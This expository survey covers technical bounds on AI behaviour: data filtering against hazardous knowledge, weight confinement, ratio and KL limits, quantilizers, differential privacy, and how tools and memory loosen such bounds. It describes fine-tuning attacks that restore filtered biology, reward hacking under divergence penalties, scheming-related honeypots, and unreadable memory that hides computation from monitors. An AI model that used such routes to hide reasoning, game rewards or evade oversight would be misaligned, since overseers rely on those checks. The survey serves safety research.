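The group then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a network's internal activity on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models none of the missing biology.

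This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, rather than having it in a suppressed form. It is weaker evidence that they would resist a determined attacker, because the fine-tuning used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect suitable text to be harder to get, since building the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000. The experiment therefore gives a rough minimum for the effort needed to restore the knowledge, and only for the attacks they tried.

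Supplying the knowledge in the prompt took almost no effort. The group wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer with a particular paper's abstract at hand, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included that abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

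O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on biology papers they had rewritten to contain false information. They expected scores to fall, but fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit quirks in the questions. If so, a change in a WMDP score does not always mean that a model has gained or lost facts.

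### Results from AI companies

Anthropic's published results are much weaker. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so two-thirds of the advantage over guessing remained. Different tests may explain part of the gap between this result and that of *Deep Ignorance*, which reports chance-level scores only for the version of the test with hidden options.

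Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well on test documents can do badly on real training data. A classifier based on a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was the best at recognizing harmful documents that a language model had written as test cases. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest this happened because the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

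OpenAI has disclosed less. In describing an open-weight model, the company mentioned filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, complains that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

In an October 2026 case involving a much larger model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks. In the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still outperformed Moonshot's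 previous model.

The comparison doesn't show what filtering from the start would achieve at this size. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the base may already have learned much about hacking. Exploiting software also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A filter can remove an account of a particular attack much more easily than the ability to read code and notice a mistake.

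### Removing single tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages in 2019, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in those pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and replaced each medical token with a marker that carries no information.

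The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When individual medical tokens were filtered out of the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects unrelated to biology.

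The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of larger ones. But larger models also relearned the filtered subject with less fine-tuning, relative to the compute used to train them. Rathi and Radford warn that the gap could eventually narrow, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is over a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so we can't tell from their data whether the gap does narrow.

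A filter will always miss some examples. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels also contained errors. When they deliberately flipped a small share of the classifier's labels, the filter became much less effective.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with labelling errors by leaving the unwanted text in the data and controlling where the network stores what it learns from it. To remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, they proceeded as follows:

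1. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology.
2. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
3. For a sample of other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. The remaining articles changed all the weights in the usual way.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

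The advantage is that unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change the reserved weights, because those weights already respond to it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject and 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total. The method made training on other subjects about 6% slower.

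They then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models until each predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the subject.

| How the model lost its biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
| Removing the reserved weights | 92 million |

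The original data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles, and restoring the subject took roughly two-thirds as much text. An attacker who needs that much gets little help from what remains in the weights. The models were very small, though, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They also expect a model treated this way to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did.

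Confining a subject to one part of a model is harder once the model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for moving hazardous knowledge from a trained mixture-of-experts model into extra experts, which the developer then deletes. After the deletion, the other weights still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 percentage points of the WMDP-Bio score, which a further clean-up step had to remove.

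### Working out a fact from scattered hints

A model could use out-of-context reasoning to infer a fact from its remaining training data, even after a filter has removed every statement of that fact. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested how well models can do this.

The researchers invented code names for five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about where each one lay relative to known cities. One statement gives the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km, which only places the city somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. Circles around three known cities normally meet at a single point, so the statements together identify the city. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer.

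Treutlein and colleagues trained ten models, each on 25,225 examples. Without writing out any reasoning, the models correctly identified the city behind a code name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about food in the unnamed city, giving 57% probability to the right dish when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. A copy that had not been fine-tuned essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, so the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the locations during training.

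Another task required the models to combine more than a hundred separate observations. The training data recorded single flips of a biased coin, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could tell which coin a model was trained on from the probabilities it gave to each answer in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

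Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable. The models often failed to describe more complicated mathematical functions, and results depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Their datasets also contained thousands of hints about each hidden fact and little else, whereas ordinary training data would mix the hints with many unrelated documents. They thought it unlikely that 2024 models could piece together anything dangerous in this way.

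In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on a different puzzle. They fine-tuned it on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. Then they showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of them, and asked for its name. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin but not reliably as either of the others. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

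In both studies the stronger model did better. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so their failures are poor evidence that a current model would fail. *Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence that it would, since its filtered models had plenty of ordinary biology to reason from and still scored at chance on the harder test. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately stopped training at a modest level of ability. A model that can work for hours and write out its reasoning has a much better chance of inferring the missing knowledge.

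### Tendencies that no document contains

Filtering has worked less well at preventing unwanted behaviour than at keeping facts out of a model. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues used a classifier to filter out harmful text as one step in training safer models. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful content sometimes resisted manipulative prompts less well than unfiltered models, after both had received safety training. They also found that the filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

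O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how specific the unwanted knowledge or behavior is. A scientific detail appears in a small number of documents, and a model trained without them is unlikely to produce it by chance. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such detail. They don't test this hypothesis directly, but work on out-of-context reasoning gives it some support. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites experiments in which models fine-tuned on insecure computer code began to misbehave in unrelated areas, and models trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in other ways as if they lived in that century. In another experiment, described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models that had learned only to pick risky options later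 described themselves as risky.

A filter that searched for documents about recklessness would have found none in that last dataset. Deception is even harder to filter out, because a model can learn what a lie is from novels, court reports and advice on surprise parties. Training that rewards convincing answers can also teach a model to deceive without any text about deception.

Developers could still withhold facts that a deceptive model would find useful. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme or sabotage, but leave the experiment to future work. Rathi and Radford mention information about honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, as another example. A capable model might infer from its other training data that such tests exist, but it could not infer which conversations auditors will read if they choose them by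 coin toss after training.

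## Limits on how far a model can depart from a trusted one

Conservation laws, depth limits and data filters constrain a model's machinery or its data, but a model can often satisfy these constraints and still behave harmfully. Other bounds apply to the behavior itself and compare the model with a reference model, a model or policy (a rule for choosing actions) that people already trust.

For a given prompt, let $r(y)$ be the probability that the reference produces the output $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that the new model does. Suppose no output is more than $c$ times likelier under the new model, so that $p(y) \le c\,r(y)$ for every $y$. Then for any set $E$ of outputs,

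$$p(E) = \sum_{y \in E} p(y) \;\le\; \sum_{y \in E} c\,r(y) = c\,r(E).$$

For example, $E$ could be the set of answers that deceive the reader. If one in a million of the reference model's answers is deceptive and $c$ is 8, at most eight in a million of the new model's answers are deceptive, regardless of how it works internally. The inequality holds for every set of answers, so nobody has to define deception before enforcing the limit.

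Software can enforce such a limit without examining any weights. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) describes a filter that draws answers from the new model until one passes a test. An answer passes if the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the trusted one is within a set limit. If the limit is 8 and half of the draws pass, discarding the rest makes each remaining answer twice as likely, so the filter guarantees that no answer is more than 16 times as likely as under the trusted model.

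### Quantilizers

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is dangerous if the score leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed the quantilizer as a safer design. It starts from a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It keeps the top fraction $q$ of that distribution by score and picks at random from those actions in proportion to their weights.

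The actions a quantilizer keeps have a total probability of $q$ under the reference. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 multiplies each by $1/q$, so $c = 1/q$, and the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference. Suppose a trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which would crash the market. If that plan has the highest score, a maximizer will always choose it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random from the top ten plans, so it chooses the crash one time in ten, which is 100 times as often as the trader.

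The protection weakens over repeated actions. If the reference does harm with probability $10^{-9}$ per action, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does harm with probability at most $10^{-7}$ per action. Over a million actions, the total probability of harm could reach 0.1.

Even this sum applies only when each harm comes from a single action. Suppose five harmless-looking steps do damage only in combination, and the reference would take all five in a row once in $10^{12}$ tries. Quantilizing each step separately can multiply that probability by $100^5$, or $10^{10}$, which raises it to 1%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent could keep the factor at 100 by quantilizing once over complete plans, but then a single choice from the top hundredth of plans has to cover everything it does.

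### Differential privacy

In differential privacy, the reference is the model that the same training procedure would have produced without one particular record. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{model in } S \text{, with the record}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{model in } S \text{, without it}] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two cases exchanged. The usual method caps how far each training example can move the weights and adds random noise to every step. Because the guarantee covers the model itself, it also covers anything that users calculate from the model's answers, however many questions they ask.

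Google's report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy. The guarantee has $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose a random ten-digit account number appears in only one such sequence. A user with one guess has a $10^{-10}$ chance of getting the number from a model trained without that sequence. With VaultGemma, the chance is at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times that, plus $\delta$, or roughly $8.5 \times 10^{-10}$.

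Each further record multiplies the factor by $e^2$. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Seven copies of a short document therefore allow a factor of $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million. If fifty sequences describe how to make a poison, the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. Differential privacy can therefore protect an account number that appears in few records, but it can't prevent a model from learning a subject that many records cover.

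Google's team tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi reply in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test is consistent with the guarantee but probably misses the sequences most likely to be memorized. Text that recurs many times is the obvious candidate, and the guarantee is weakest for such text.

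The noise also makes the model considerably less capable. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2. The *VaultGemma* paper estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy on science topics was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

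### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. For each protected work, they compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to that work. A model is near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, no output is more than $2^k$ times as likely as it is under the safe model. A safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long poem it has never seen, so multiplying that probability by even a large factor leaves it tiny.

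Their basic method needs no noise:

1. Split the training data into two halves, so that each protected work appears in only one of them.
2. Train a model on each half.
3. Give every output the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescale so that the total is 1.

Suppose each model has memorized a different poem and prints it half the time, and the two models otherwise agree. Each poem has zero probability under the model that wasn't trained on it, so the combined model never prints either poem. In general, the factor is at most $1/(1 - d)$, where $d$ is the share of probability on which the two models differ. Here $d$ is one half, so the factor is at most 2.

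Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. One of his constructions relies on the rescaling. For example, one model might always print a certain poem when someone describes the poem's theme, while the model trained on the other half gives that poem a probability of perhaps $10^{-300}$. The first model gives every other output a probability of zero, so only the poem has a nonzero probability after step 3, and rescaling raises that probability to 100%. The theorem still holds, but $d$ is almost exactly 1 for that prompt, so the permitted factor is enormous.

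Cohen's other construction leaks the training data even though the factor is close to 1 for every prompt. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The new model answers prompt number $i$ with a coin that gives the $i$-th bit of its training data 53.6% of the time, so no answer is more than 1.08 times as likely as under the safe model. A user who sends each prompt ten thousand times and takes the majority answer can recover the entire dataset.

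Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Later work has kept the definition but changed how the budget is set. A factor of 1.01 per token compounds to $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, over 1,000 tokens. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) therefore fixes one budget for the whole output, measured against a model trained only on permissively licensed text. This deals with long answers, but each new prompt still starts with a fresh budget, which Cohen's coin-flip example relies on.

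Cohen's own remedy is to apply differential privacy to a dataset in which no protected work influences more than one item. The risk then grows with both the number of protected works and $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and 200,000 works, the combined factor is about 30 million. He calls it "hopeless" to build such a dataset for training a large model from scratch, though he thinks a dataset of tens of thousands of items would be feasible.

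### Why a limit on the average is weaker

Developers who fine-tune language models seldom cap the ratio for every output. They commonly use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate during training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

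$$D(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{r(y)},$$

which is the average logarithm of the ratio, in units called nats. An average can stay small while a few outputs have enormous ratios.

Suppose the reference performs some harmful act with probability $10^{-9}$. The new model performs it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. The act is now ten million times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference's could never exceed 0.15, the act would be at most 1.16 times as likely.

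A safer reference helps little when only the average divergence is limited. If the reference performed the act a thousand times less often, a cap on the ratio would make the bound a thousand times lower, but a divergence of 0.15 nats would still allow the act 0.7% of the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies a simpler and looser bound to this penalty, under which the probability of any event changes by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, or 27 percentage points for 0.15 nats. Vyas and colleagues derive a ratio bound from the average, but only by assuming that the ratio is rarely far from its typical value, and they add a leftover probability for the cases where it is.

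*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward contains errors, a limit on divergence from the reference model can fail badly, depending on how rare extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference earns a reward above a million with probability $10^{-12}$, as it would if the chance of exceeding $t$ were $1/t^2$. A new model that does so with probability $10^{-5}$ can raise its average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence from the reference of less than 0.0002 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, which is not heavy-tailed, reaching a reward above a million with probability $10^{-5}$ would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

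With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward at almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty on divergence works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of real usefulness, in that relaxing it makes the best model as useful as one likes. They tested two reward models on tens of thousands of token sequences and found mostly light tails. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

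A reward that is only ever 0 or 1, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoids the problem of extreme values. It also brings back a cap on the ratio, at least in theory. If $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty and $R(y)$ the reward, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between them as

$$p(y) = \frac{r(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z$ can't be less than 1, no output is more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times likelier than under the reference. For $\beta = 0.1$ that is about 22,000, and for $\beta = 0.01$ it is $e^{100}$. The cap applies only to a model that has reached this optimum exactly, which real training does not guarantee.

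The formula also shows that every passing output gets the same boost, whether it solves the problem or cheats the test. If 5% of the reference's passing programs are cheats, 5% of the optimal model's are too. Moya and colleagues make the general point that a penalty of this kind limits the size of a change but not its direction.

### Whether the reference is safe

Each of these bounds multiplies the trusted model's rate of harm or adds to it, so using one requires knowing that rate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a quantilizer's trusted distribution would come from. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which controls risk by capping the ratio, assumes a safe starting policy.

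To be 95% confident that a reference does harm less than once in a billion answers, a tester needs about three billion answers without a failure, and the result covers only prompts like those in the test. If a user finds a prompt that makes the reference misbehave, the bound gives no protection. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate rare harms, but it does not prove a bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does prove bounds, by adding up the probabilities of harmful outputs that a search has found. These are lower bounds on the probability of harm, so they can show that a reference is unsafe but not that it is safe.

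The trusted model is often one trained to imitate people. Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that such a model may not be trustworthy even if the people are. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out acts that the people would never perform, so it gives them some probability. Reinforcement learning can then train the new model to perform those acts. Even if the new model and the people are both close to the imitator, the divergence of the new model from the people can be infinite.

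The researchers tested a version of this with Mixtral, an open language model. It played a teacher in a conversation and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the allowed divergence. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

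When Michael Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the divergence per token fell, but the silences became no less frequent. They conclude that developers should monitor total divergence. They propose an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks for help when those probabilities are too low to act on. Under their assumptions, a model that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

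### Whether useful work fits inside the budget

The inequality $p(E) \le c\,r(E)$ holds for good events as well as bad ones. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and does harm once in a billion. A developer who can tolerate harm once in ten million attempts can set $c = 100$, and the new model will then solve the problem at most once in ten thousand attempts. Raising its success rate to one half requires $c = 500{,}000$, which also allows harm once in 2,000 attempts. But if the reference already succeeds 5% of the time, $c = 20$ would in principle allow the new model to succeed every time, while limiting harm to once in 50 million attempts.

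The method therefore suits tasks that the reference can already do fairly often. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the same point about divergence penalties. If the reference is weak, a strict penalty limits performance, and a loose one lets the model exploit mistakes in the reward.

Sometimes no penalty weight works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small simulated worlds: a safe one, one that exploits a faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. It tests whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. In the Rocks & Diamonds world, no weight did so in any of ten runs. In Absent Supervisor, some weight did so in every run for one type of policy and in about half the runs for the other.

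## Tools, memory and the boundary a bound depends on

Bounds on a network's information, computation or storage treat the network as a calculation with a fixed input. But many products built on language models also search the web, run programs, save notes, and exchange messages with people and other models. All of these move information across the network's boundary, so a bound that ignores them may not hold for the product even if it is correct for the network.

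### The balance rule

Physicists keep track of flows with a simple rule, which applies to any boundary and to any quantity that can be added up:

$$\text{change inside} = \text{production inside} + \text{net flow in across the boundary}.$$

The rule alone excludes nothing, because some combination of production and flow can account for any change. Physical laws restrict production. Nothing can create or destroy energy, so its production is zero. Processes can create entropy but not destroy it (apart from tiny fluctuations), so its production is zero or more. Excluding an event also requires knowing the flow.

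A refrigerator shows why the boundary matters. Suppose it is 275 K inside and 300 K in the kitchen, and the machine removes 1,000 joules of heat from the food. The food's entropy falls by 1,000/275, or 3.64 joules per kelvin. Someone who drew the boundary around the food and ignored the heat leaving it would think the second law had failed. But if the motor uses 200 joules of electrical work, the kitchen receives 1,200 joules of heat and gains 1,200/300, or 4.00 joules per kelvin. With the boundary around the whole kitchen, including the refrigerator, entropy has risen by 0.36 joules per kelvin.

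The wider boundary also gives a useful limit for every refrigerator design. Moving those 1,000 joules takes at least 91 joules of work, because with any less the total entropy would fall.

### Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age

In 1862 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, tried to calculate how long ago the Earth's crust had solidified. Underground measurements showed that rock gets about 1 °F hotter for every 50 feet of depth, so heat must be escaping from the planet. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* he assumed that the Earth had started as solid rock at a single high temperature, and that its surface had then cooled quickly and stayed cool.

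Under those assumptions a cooled outer layer grows slowly thicker, and the temperature near the surface rises less and less steeply with depth. If the rock started $V$ degrees hotter than the surface, then after time $t$ the rise per foot is

$$G = \frac{V}{\sqrt{\pi \kappa t}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{V^2}{\pi \kappa G^2},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used a value of 400 square feet per year, based on measurements near Edinburgh. With $V$ at 7,000 °F and $G$ at 1/50, the formula gives about 98 million years. Raising $V$ to 10,000 °F doubles the answer. He allowed a wide margin for the unknown properties of very hot rock and concluded that the crust had probably solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago.

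He later narrowed this range. *On the Age of the World*, an 1895 article in the *Geological Magazine*, puts his revised figure at about 24 million years. He had also calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years on the energy released when gravity pulled it together. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) suggests that the agreement between the two estimates strengthened his confidence.

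Kelvin's 1862 paper also contains a sound argument from the impossibility of perpetual motion. The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions heat the Earth's interior, and that electric currents driven by this heat separate the products, so that the reactions can continue forever. Kelvin compared this to a clock that winds itself. A chemical source that gradually ran out would break no law. Kelvin admitted that such a source was not absolutely impossible, but left it out because he thought it extremely improbable.

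Conduction can draw heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres of rock in 100 million years. If we draw the boundary around that layer, then in Kelvin's model practically no heat is produced inside it or flows into it from the rock below.

In 1895 John Perry, an engineer and Kelvin's former assistant, challenged the assumption about heat flow. If the deep interior could circulate, even very slowly, it would keep bringing heat to the base of the outer layer, and the steep increase in temperature with depth near the surface would last much longer. Perry calculated that with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a freely circulating interior, the measurements fitted any age up to two or three billion years.

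Kelvin thought circulation was impossible because the tides show that the Earth is about as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years. He alluded to shoemaker's wax, which Kelvin had used in a demonstration. The wax seems solid, but within a year bullets placed on top had sunk through it and corks underneath had risen. Kelvin's reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, attacked a different suggestion of Perry's, that rock conducts heat better when it is hotter. New experiments counted against that suggestion, but they did not rule out other ways for heat to reach the outer layer.

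In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat. According to American Scientist, including this heat would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, though many people still believe it was what he had missed. The heat comes from the whole 2,900-kilometre depth of the mantle, and only about 5% of the mantle's volume lies in the layer that conduction could have cooled. A missing source of energy does explain Kelvin's error about the Sun, which runs on nuclear fusion.

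Geologists now put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years, nearly 190 times Kelvin's figure of 24 million. His mathematics was correct, and repeating his calculation with modern values for the rock's properties still gives only 24 to 96 million years. So more precise measurements of those properties would not have exposed the mistake.

### What crosses the boundary of an AI system

For knowledge, the balance rule is a theorem of information theory. Let $S$ be a secret, $W$ a model's weights, and $F$ everything that reaches the model from outside while it is in use. Then

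$$I(S;W,F) = I(S;W) + I(S;F \mid W) \;\le\; I(S;W) + \text{number of bits in } F.$$

The data-processing inequality implies that the system can gain information about the secret only from its input, and at most one bit for each bit of input. This limit offers little protection, because a 128-bit key fits into 16 bytes, less than a short sentence. Someone therefore has to establish that the incoming text contains nothing about the secret, rather than only measure its volume.

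Different inflows loosen different bounds.

| Inflow | Bounds it loosens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Knowledge, symmetry | A pasted abstract supplies filtered biology, or labels such as A and B reveal the order of options |
| Search | Knowledge, stored bits, symmetry | The model looks up a fact that its weights have no room for |
| Code execution | Serial steps | A short program runs billions of steps in sequence |
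| Saved notes | Stored bits, and serial steps if people can't read the notes | The notes from a year of work exceed the capacity of the weights |
| Other agents | Knowledge, stored bits, serial steps | A model trained on unfiltered data answers a question |
| Users | Knowledge, serial steps | A chemist reports a measurement or the result of a long calculation |

The prompt is the most familiar of these inflows, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments it was enough to defeat data filtering. Search does the same on a larger scale. It can also undo a symmetry that someone has enforced. For example, software that hides job applicants' names achieves little if the model can search for a paper listed in an applicant's file, because the results will probably include the author's name.

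Code execution has the largest effect on serial steps. A single forward pass of the largest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 11,662, while an ordinary processor runs about three billion steps per second. A model that can't follow a long shuffle of five cups in one pass can write a few lines of code that track the cups through any number of moves. The order of the cups after each move then never appears in the chain of thought. A monitor can still read the program, which is easy if it is ten lines long but much harder if it is a large package the model has downloaded.

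Whether those steps count depends on where the system's boundary lies. Sheffield and colleagues define an AI system to include a model with saved memories, or a group of models that communicate. They exclude people and any computers the model reaches through tools, so an hour of code execution adds nothing to the depth they measure. They also exclude training, which passes information from a network's outputs back to its earlier layers in unreadable form and would give every model an enormous depth. These choices suit their aim of comparing architectures, but a low depth doesn't limit how much computation a product can use.

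### Memory that people cannot read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why a persistent memory can leave opaque serial depth, the longest stretch of computation that people can't read, with no upper limit. Suppose one forward pass has a depth of at most $D$, and the model can save lists of activations for later use:

1. The model saves an item after a computation of up to $D$ steps.
2. In a later session it reads the item, works on it further, and saves the result. That result can depend on a chain of $2D$ unreadable steps.
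3. After $n$ rounds the chain can be $nD$ steps long.

The number of layers, the width of the network and the length of the text do not limit $n$. If the model saves its notes as ordinary text, each note counts as a readable step and resets the count to zero, so the depth stays at $D$ however many notes there are.

Messages between agents work the same way. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, a group of models that communicate in text has the depth of a single forward pass, while a group that exchanges activations has the depth of the longest chain of exchanges. Some experimental models also update their weights while answering. Sheffield and colleagues count those updates as unreadable memory too, though they think the simplest versions are debatable.

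Counting calls to the model, or writes to its memory, would restore a bound. But if a model with a depth of 11,662 updated an unreadable memory a thousand times a day, the bound after a year would be about 4.3 billion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think such bounds would probably be too high to provide any assurance. Requiring the memory to be text is better because people can inspect it, although a model could still write it in a code.

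### What external memory adds to a fixed model

Readable memory removes any limit on the total amount a system can compute. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved this for an existing language model without changing its weights.

The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a short list of rules and an endless tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one symbol, and its rules and current state then determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation if its tape starts with the right symbols.

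A language model that always gives the same answer to the same input, and whose input has a maximum length, is much weaker. It has only finitely many possible inputs, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton, which cannot, for example, check whether brackets match in expressions of unlimited length.

Schuurmans took Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and connected it to a memory of named entries. The combined system repeats a short cycle:

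1. A simple program fetches the next prompt from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. The model replies with a line of text that gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt.
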